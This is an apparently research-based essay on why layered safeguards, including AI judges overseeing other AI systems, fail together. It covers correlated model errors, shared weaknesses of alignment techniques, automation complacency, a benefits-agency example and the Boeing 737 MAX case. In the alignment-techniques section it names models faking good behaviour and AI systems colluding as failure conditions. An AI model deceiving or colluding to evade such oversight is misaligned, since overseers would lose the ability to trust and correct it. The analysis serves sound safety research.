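
When organizations use AI systems to check other AI systems, it matters for safety how similar their mistakes are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity for 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. They had to adjust for accuracy, because accurate models often agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement is no evidence that their mistakes are linked. Their measure is zero when models agree as often as chance predicts and one when they agree completely. It also accounts for which wrong answer a model favors and how strongly.

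They then sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Comparing across developers makes it less likely that shared ancestry within one company explains the trend, but it doesn't identify the cause. The tests were also multiple-choice, which is quite different from the work of a reviewer reading a file.

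More recent models also make strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that is about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The measured rate was 7.7 times the rate expected under independence. The paper estimates that the three judges together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

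Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels. When a trusted label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly will appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges (five small open models, each prompted in two ways). But wrong labels would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time than of a weaker judge's.

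Older models show a similar pattern in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event increases the error of every forecaster who thought it unlikely. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) likewise found that stacked AI judges of agent actions add less protection than multiplication predicts.

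Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in coding, where stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The two findings may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability, while the coding study compared strong models with many weaker ones, whose simple mistakes they avoided. Hossain and colleagues found a similar contrast, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. The coding study also left out the largest models of its time, so the evidence that the best models share mistakes with each other seems stronger than the evidence against it.

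That suggests mixing strong and weak checkers, but the benefit is uncertain, because an independent checker helps only if it is also reasonably accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group's effective size doubled from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the same 400 pairs, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate.

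### Shared weaknesses in AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai, whose ten-technique calculation showed the appeal of layering, also considered the opposite extreme. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and always fail together, they protect no better than one. To see how close AI safety research might be to that extreme, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend.

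They asked which of seven conditions would leave each technique with a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's cost.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task sets off bad behavior in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
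- Models carry their safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They answered each question by argument, drawing on published research where it existed.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written principles | 6 |
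| Weak-to-strong generalization | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

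The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. Scientist AI does not, but its major drawback is that such systems would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future.

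This is an exploratory exercise, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, and it contains no measured failure rates. A "non-negligible chance" could be 2% or 60%, so β can't be calculated from the table. Two techniques may also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. Some of the overlap follows from the method, because Dung and Mai looked at general weaknesses that many techniques might share and set aside those specific to one. Some entries are also doubtful, because Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table but treat both as possible in the accompanying discussion. They left out monitoring and other controls applied after training, which might fail for different reasons. The comparison is most useful as a list of dependencies to test.

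Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. At the accident rate it hopes for, the benefits agency would wait an average of 333 years to see one accident.

It is much easier to show that safeguards are dependent than that they are independent. Suppose the agency plants 1,000 errors in fictitious claims and follows them through the four safeguards other than appeals. If each safeguard independently misses 10% of errors, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one error gets past all four. With β = 0.1, about ten errors would. If none got through, the agency could rule out a joint miss rate much above 0.3%, but that is still 30 times the rate expected if the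 safeguards were independent. The agency would also learn nothing new about appeals, because fictitious claims cannot reproduce cases in which the claimant is too ill to appeal.

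## Why safeguards weaken at the same time

The benefits agency's five safeguards belong to people in different offices, so it isn't obvious why all five would weaken in the same two years. One explanation is shared pressure, such as a budget cut or a surge in claims that strains every office at once. The other is dependence, in which one safeguard weakens for its own reasons and those that relied on it then weaken too. An investigator with good records could often tell the two apart, because shared pressure should weaken several safeguards at about the same time, while dependence should weaken them one after another. Both happened at Bhopal, where the plan to sell the plant put pressure on everything and the failures of one pump disabled much of the equipment around it.

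### The push toward the limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes broke; beyond the second, the staff cannot cope with the workload; and beyond the third, an accident can happen. Within these boundaries, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for methods that take less effort. Both pressures move practice toward the third boundary, though nobody wants this to happen.

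People usually notice quickly when they approach the first two edges, because overspending appears in the accounts and overwork is exhausting. The third edge is harder to see, and defense in depth hides it further. When someone breaches one defense, the others still hold, so the breach has "no immediate, visible effect." Rasmussen concludes that layered defenses are likely to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

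He also points out that how much one person can safely relax a safeguard depends on what other people have done to theirs. Suppose a caseworker stops opening the original documents for routine claims. This may do little harm while the competence bound sends every difficult claim elsewhere. If another office then loosens the bound, her habit becomes dangerous even though she hasn't changed it.

Rasmussen's main example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had moved the ship to a route where the berth required a different docking procedure, and they were pressing the crew to work faster. Several departments made these decisions, each trying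 to keep its own costs down, and none could easily see what the others were doing.

The same pressure can affect the outside organizations that are supposed to resist it. In his analysis of tanker and ferry accidents, Rasmussen argues that a depressed shipping market in the 1980s left insurers and national authorities competing for business and unable to act as a check. Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify that ships are sound. The slump therefore gave owners a reason to cut corners and weakened the organizations that might have stopped them.

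Rasmussen offers a way of picturing the problem. He does not estimate how strong the forces are or how fast practice moves, and his cases are all famous accidents, so the objections about hindsight and selection apply to him too. He also allows that a safety campaign can push the other way and hold practice back from the edge, but only for as long as somebody keeps it going.

Pressure doesn't always fall evenly, either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives figures for ICLR, a large AI research conference where reviewers assess each paper and "area chairs" weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule that made authors review each other's work, but the rule didn't cover area chairs, whose number grew by only 31.9%.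 The average area chair therefore had about a fifth more papers to handle, while the average reviewer probably had fewer. The figures don't show whether decisions got worse, but they show that a surge can strain one layer of review and spare another if only one gets enough extra people.

AI can cause this sort of surge because an organization can multiply the work its machines do without hiring anyone to check it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of interacting AI agents can fail. At the benefits agency, if automated decisions doubled, so would the odd cases for the analysts, the files for the caseworkers and the signatures for the manager.

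### Practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Several safeguards should have prevented this. The aircraft carried electronic equipment for telling friend from foe, but it partly failed. Controllers watching the area from a radar plane communicated badly. The fighter pilots flew past the helicopters for a look, but mistook them for Iraqi ones.

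Scott Snook, a former military engineer who studied the shootdown, blamed what he called practical drift. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a guide to the subject, quotes his definition: "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." Each group adapts the rules to its own work. The adaptation causes no trouble, and through repetition people come to regard it as legitimate. In Snook's account, these local habits may do little harm while the groups work separately. But each group still assumes the others are following the written rules, and one day an event forces them to rely on that assumption.

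Practical drift doesn't require strong pressure. Accidents are rare, so every group can go years without any sign that its habits are unsafe. All of the groups can drift over the same years without influencing each other.

Some safety researchers doubt that drift is usually harmful. The same guide quotes Sidney Dekker's remark that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents, and Erik Hollnagel's view that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success," in which they learn to handle uncertainty. Rasmussen partly agrees, observing that nobody follows rules to the letter and that civil servants can stage a strike by following them exactly. A gap between the manual and actual practice is therefore poor evidence of erosion. A caseworker who skips a page of the form that never matters and spends the time on pay records may catch more errors.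 To show erosion, an assessor would have to measure whether the safeguard's miss rate had gone up.

### What the safeguards supply to each other

Shared pressure could weaken five safeguards even if they were unconnected. But the agency's safeguards are connected, because information constantly passes between them and they all rely on capable people.

| From | To | What it supplies | What happens without it |
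|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Monitoring | Reports of errors that looked normal in the data | Analysts watch only for the kinds of error they already know |
| Verification | Competence bound | A record of how often the system is wrong on each type of claim | The agency sets the bound by guesswork or on misleading figures |
| Monitoring | Accountability gate | An up-to-date account of how well the system works | The manager approves decisions without knowing the risk |
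| Accountability gate | The other four | A reason to act on bad news | Staff find problems that nobody fixes |
| Human skill | All five | The ability to recognize a wrong decision | Each safeguard continues but catches less |

The link from verification to the competence bound is especially easy to misread, because worse checking makes the AI system look better. Suppose 8% of the stop orders the system proposes for seasonal workers are wrong. Staff decide these claims for now, but the agency will hand any type of claim over to the system once its recorded error rate falls below 5%. If caseworkers miss 10% of the errors, they will record an error rate of 7.2%, and the claims will stay with staff. If they get careless and miss 40%, they will record 4.8%, and the agency will let the system decide. Both safeguards will then have weakened, but the only recorded change will be a lower error rate.

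Monitoring can mislead the manager in a similar way. Rasmussen treats safety as a problem of feedback control, like keeping a room at a set temperature, and notes that no control system performs better than its measurements. If the analysts only count appeals, the manager can't tell whether a fall in the number means that the system is making fewer mistakes or that claimants have given up.

Information also has to reach somebody who must act on it. In the Robodebt scheme, the tribunal's rulings did not. An analyst whose warnings are never acted on will probably write fewer of them, so weaker accountability also weakens monitoring.

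These links form a loop, so a weakness in one safeguard can spread to all the others. If fewer people appeal, the analysts learn of fewer errors and send the manager reassuring reports. The manager then moves some caseworkers to other duties. Those who remain check less carefully, so the recorded error rate falls and the agency loosens the bound. The AI system can also be part of the loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor oversight may therefore become part of the training. If the agency retrained its system on caseworkers' decisions, the system would learn from every error they had missed as if it were a correct answer.

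But the agency would not be safer if it cut the links, because the lessons of successful appeals travel along them too.

### Counting on somebody else

A safeguard can also weaken because the others seem strong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire for three reasons. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Each guard may make less effort because they expect the others to respond, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, connects shirking to the bystander effect, psychologists' finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

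Design reviews may have the same problem. NASA's Genesis capsule crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. This is a guess about one crash, and supporting it would take a comparison with spacecraft that had fewer reviewers.

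The effect of shirking depends on how strong it is, which nobody had measured when Sagan wrote. In his numerical example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are independent, two guards give 84% protection, but protection then falls with each added guard and reaches zero at six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each new guard removed 15% of the others' current effectiveness instead of 15 points. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If each new guard removes only 5%, protection climbs to nearly 100%.

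Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Guards who expect attackers to outnumber them may run away, and a larger force can require two people for any critical task. Interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants suggested that their work had suffered after regulators ordered tighter security, but the reasons Bunn lists are long hours, hurried hiring and training, and low pay, which are better examples of shared pressure than of shirking. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's argument, shirking on its own made extra guards inefficient but did not make security worse. The simulation also relies on assumed numbers, so it can test only whether Sagan's conclusions follow from his premises.

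The agency could tolerate some shirking. If the safeguards failed independently, five weakened safeguards that each missed 30% of errors would together still let through far fewer than one safeguard at full strength. The larger danger is that people relax because of beliefs about the other safeguards that may be out of date. Caseworkers who knew that monitoring had lapsed might read each file more carefully and so compensate for the lapse. But they are unlikely to know, for the reason Rasmussen gave, so they may stay relaxed long after the other safeguards have become unreliable.

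### When repair falls behind

All safeguards need upkeep, and a simple model shows why slower upkeep can matter as much as greater pressure. The model is an illustration with invented numbers. Pressure adds *d* percentage points to a safeguard's miss rate every month. Repair, which includes retraining, audits and rule changes, removes a share *r* of the excess above the original rate. The excess stops growing when the two are equal:

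*d* = *r* × excess, so excess = *d*/*r*

With *d* at 0.5 points and *r* at 0.25, the excess settles at 2 points, and a safeguard that originally missed 10% of errors misses 12%. If *r* falls to 0.025 under the same pressure, the excess settles at 20 points and the miss rate at 30%.

The change is also slow. In the first month after repair slows down, the miss rate rises from 12% to 12.45%. It reaches about 17% after a year, 20% after two years and 26% after five. A supervisor comparing each month with the last would have trouble telling the increase from noise.

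The agency's safeguards depend on much of the same repair work. One small team might read the appeal rulings, pass the lessons to the caseworkers and analysts, and recommend changes to the competence bound. If the agency closed that team, *r* would fall for several safeguards at once. If the miss rate of each of the five safeguards rose from 12% to 30% as a result, the joint miss rate would rise nearly a hundredfold, even if their failures were independent.

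So far *r* has been fixed, but if the safeguards help to repair each other, it should fall as they weaken. Suppose all five have the same excess, and *r* falls steadily from 0.25 at zero excess to zero at 20 points. With *d* at 0.5, the excess settles at 2.3 points, not much more than when *r* was fixed. With *d* at 1, it settles at 5.5. With *d* above 1.25, it never settles, because repair can't keep up at any level of excess. If *d* were 1.3, a fixed *r* of 0.25 would hold the excess to 5.2 points. With a declining *r*, the excess would spend about five years between 8 and 12 points, where it might look stable, before accelerating.

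Real repair is less regular than this. A scandal can lead to an inquiry that fixes many things at once. Errors may also become easier to notice as they become more common. In that case, *r* would rise as the safeguards weakened, which would tend to stop the decline. We can't tell from the model which effect is stronger. An agency could begin to find out by recording how long each fault takes to correct and checking whether that time is growing.

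### Whether doctors detect less after using AI

Human skill supports all five safeguards, so anything that erodes it could weaken them together. Many people worry that AI erodes skill by taking over the practice that maintains it. Researchers have tested this idea on one task at a time, and the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

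In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centers in Poland. It compared the three months before the centers introduced such a system with the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations and found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

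The cause is less certain. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists long-term trends, the season and a change in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. If the centers tended to use AI for patients more likely to have growths, doctors would have found fewer growths in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined. The association with AI remained after a statistical adjustment that, according to HMP Global Learning Network, included the patients' age and sex. But an adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Romańczyk told Fortune's Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI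 was part of the reason.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the third. Six doctors did worse in the third phase than in the first, five did better, and two hardly changed. While they had the AI, the less experienced doctors found more growths, but the experienced ones did not.

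The Norwegian trial was small. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors may improve or decline over two years whatever tools they use. The result for the six experienced doctors is still fairly informative. Their odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after using AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated a fall of 31%. The two studies counted different things, so the comparison is rough, but a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors.

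The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed one center for three years and matched more than 4,700 examinations. Doctors there did not get worse at unassisted work after the center began using AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that people may learn a lot in three years for other reasons.

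The three results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues observe that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps regular use of AI changes how carefully people look, and the effect wears off when they stop using it. The Polish study's conclusion refers to a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour," which could mean a loss of skill or a change in attention. A temporary effect would still matter to the benefits agency, whose AI system is never unavailable for long.

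### Attention and skill

Gan and Gan distinguish three problems that can look the same from outside. A reviewer may not have been following the situation, may defer to the machine, or may have lost the ability to judge. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention can start again as soon as somebody tells her the machine is off, but one who has lost her skill needs practice first.

Evidence for the first problem is fairly strong. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated system less closely than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to perform flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it had varied. Volunteers who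 only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. The experiment comes close to testing Sagan's argument in a laboratory, because people relaxed when another safeguard seemed dependable. The results also suggest that heavy workloads make complacency worse, so shared pressure could increase it.

Professionals become complacent too. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which airline pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though information that would have revealed the mistake was available. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts are susceptible to automation bias and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. A reminder to "check carefully" would therefore probably not help much at the agency.

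Evidence that skill itself fades comes mainly from aviation. Gan and Gan report a simulator study in which pilots who relied on automation had kept their hand control of the aircraft better than the mental skills needed for manual flight. This is worrying for caseworkers, whose work is almost entirely mental. In a separate study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that practice caused the difference. The US aviation regulator was nonetheless concerned enough to encourage more manual flying in 2013. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

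### What AI might do to its overseers

Most recent writing about AI agents makes claims that go beyond these measurements. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Users must approve an agent's actions again and again, and after a while many stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, messages and code faster than anyone can review them. Because the agent does the work, its users get less practice at the judgments they are supposed to make.

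Their paper supports its argument with other people's studies, which vary in how directly they bear on oversight. Among the more relevant are interviews in which experienced programmers described treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts would miss any error the tests don't cover, but interviews cannot show how many errors are missed or whether the programmers used to catch more. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, which falls far short of showing that they would miss a mistake in somebody else's work. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Gan and Gan describe, found that AI assistance can affect how well people learn a new programming library, depending on how they use it. The participants were learning a skill,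 so the experiment does not show how fast experts lose theirs.

Gan and Gan offer a different argument, in which human checking weakens without anyone being careless. In their mathematical model, an organization pays to keep its staff in practice, and the staff's skill helps catch errors whether or not an automated checker is working. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so each extra hour of practice is worth less while the checker works. The organization sensibly pays for less practice, knowing that skill will fade.

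In one numerical example, an organization with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and an organization with the weakest checker catches 86.8%. When their checkers first fail, the first organization catches 21.5% and the second catches 75%. The first organization then starts to retrain, and within ten periods the gap narrows to 6 points.

These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Most importantly, the model treats human skill and the checker as substitutes, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make an expert's judgment more valuable. Even by the model's figures, the better checker can be the better choice. If detection during every failure stayed as low as it was at the start, the first organization would still catch more errors overall unless its checker was down more than about 19% of the time.

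An average like this is reassuring only if errors arrive at a steady rate whether or not the checker is working. A change in the benefit rules might confuse the agency's AI system and its automated checker in the same week. Errors would then peak just when caseworkers had to find them unaided. If the agency had also let its appeals and monitoring decline because the checker was so good, those safeguards would be at their weakest then too.

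## How a combined risk is accepted without anyone deciding to accept it

Managers acting within their powers could have approved every one of those declines at the benefits agency. The approvals would all be on file, but nobody would have agreed to run the agency with every safeguard weaker at once. The argument that an organization can end up in this position has three premises and a conclusion:

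1. Each change to a safeguard lay within the authority of the person who made it.
2. Each change was reasonable if the other safeguards were working.
3. Nobody had both the information to judge the joint state and a duty to judge it.
4. The organization therefore ran with a combined risk that nobody had decided to accept.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the organization keeps going unless somebody stops it. The agency works this way, processing claims every day without asking anyone for permission to continue. If nobody there judges the joint state, the payments and stop orders still go out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement in a rocket launch, where launch control asks every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

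### Five defensible changes

Suppose the agency's five managers each make one change to save money.

| Safeguard | Change | Why it seems safe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Analysts stop watching decisions on weekends | A caseworker checks every stop order anyway |
| Verification | Caseworkers read only the documents the system cites | Staff decide the unusual claims themselves |
| Competence bound | The system may decide seasonal workers' claims | Caseworkers and analysts would notice a run of mistakes |
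| Contestability | Claimants have two weeks to appeal instead of four | Few wrong decisions should get that far |
| Accountability gate | The manager signs stop orders in batches of 50 | A caseworker has already checked each one |

The agency lets managers weaken a safeguard as long as it would still expect less than one accident a century. Each change raises one safeguard's miss rate from 10% to 25%. Every manager assumes that the other four safeguards still miss 10% and fail independently, and so calculates

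300 × 0.25 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0075 accidents a year, or one in 133 years.

All five changes pass. Together they give

300 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.29 accidents a year, or one in 3.4 years.

If the second manager had known about the first change, she would have calculated one accident in 53 years and would have had to reject her own change. The rule was strict enough to stop the process after one change, but only if the managers had up-to-date figures for each other's safeguards.

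Loosening the competence bound also affects verification, so a manager with formal authority over one safeguard can have unacknowledged power over another. The first premise is therefore less secure than it seems, even though each manager changed only the safeguard they ran. If the agency had required consent from everyone a change affected, going ahead without it would have been an ordinary breach of the rules.

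The second premise may not hold for every manager, because the five reasons in the table cannot all stay true. The first manager to act was right that the other four safeguards were sound. By the time the fifth acted, none of the other four was. Whether the fifth acted reasonably depends on how hard it would have been to find this out. Having relied on a contractor's reassuring monthly reports is a better excuse than not having asked four colleagues down the hall. The premise is false for any manager who had good reason to doubt the other safeguards and went ahead.

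The third premise matters most. It covers people who know a great deal but have no duty to combine what they know, and people who have that duty but never see the figures. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, describe a "governance vacuum" of this kind. In public bodies, the IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement units each have a defined mandate, but none covers frontline employees' use of AI tools, so no unit is accountable when something goes wrong. Salahuddin and colleagues attribute the vacuum to mandates that predate such tools, not to negligence. Their typology comes from a review of earlier literature, so it doesn't show how common the vacuum is.

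The gap can also lie between two teams that each have a clear owner. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that software managers assign risk by component, which leaves the connections between components unowned. One team's system might produce an estimate that another team's system treats as a fact. Iyer's example is the averaged incomes in Robodebt. The paper's main evidence is a model of invented teams and scenarios. Iyer shows that its central result disappears without the assumption that teams working with AI agents have no named owner for these connections. The model therefore shows what could happen when nobody owns the connections, but it is not evidence that real teams leave them unowned.

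### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard the two planes, both Boeing 737 MAXs. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. The most detailed account of how Boeing developed MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

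In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit higher and further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was pitched up steeply. In one test maneuver, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken, when the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires a smooth response. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings. When these didn't solve the problem, it added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down.

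The plane's original MCAS acted only at high speed, when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act without a high G-force, so one false reading of the angle of attack was enough to trigger it. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing had built an earlier MCAS with more protection for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

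Boeing employees noticed the weak points one at a time. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's adjustments, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, apart from the possibility that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. At a review meeting two days later, participants decided that other systems would also react to a false reading and that there was "no need to redesign."

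Boeing relied on pilots to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, assuming they would treat it like a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic." Six internal documents mentioned this result between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

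On March 30, 2016, about three hours after Boeing's program leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing's stated reason was that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. The single sensor seemed acceptable because pilots were expected to recognize a malfunction, and leaving MCAS out of their manual seemed acceptable because it was expected to almost never act.

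The FAA might have noticed this circularity, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. The FAA had kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December and the other in January 2017. It certified the plane that March. The process produced 88 issue papers on features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

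After the crashes, an international panel of regulators and NASA experts examined the process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, which worked for "discrete changes" but did not adequately deal with their cumulative effects. The documents the FAA received did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, and Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through disconnected groups. The panel thought that FAA staff who understood the whole system would probably have asked for a special paper on it, which would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

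Most aviation regulators delegate, and the panel judged that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. The FAA's Boeing office had too few specialists to stay properly involved, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft.

### How well the premises fit the 737 MAX

Official findings support the first premise. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The audit also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that employees doing the FAA's work were adequately independent of the company, as Fierce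 Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports. These employees may therefore not have had enough freedom to reject the Boeing work they had the authority to approve.

The second premise is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues note that each change to MCAS came with an assessment that found it acceptable. But Boeing's own files contained the ten-second test, and a reasonable engineer who had seen it would not have counted on a four-second response. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. So the pilots were a doubtful safeguard from the start. The original hazard assessment is a better example of erosion, because it may have been adequate when the software could move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees but no longer was when the limit rose to 2.5.

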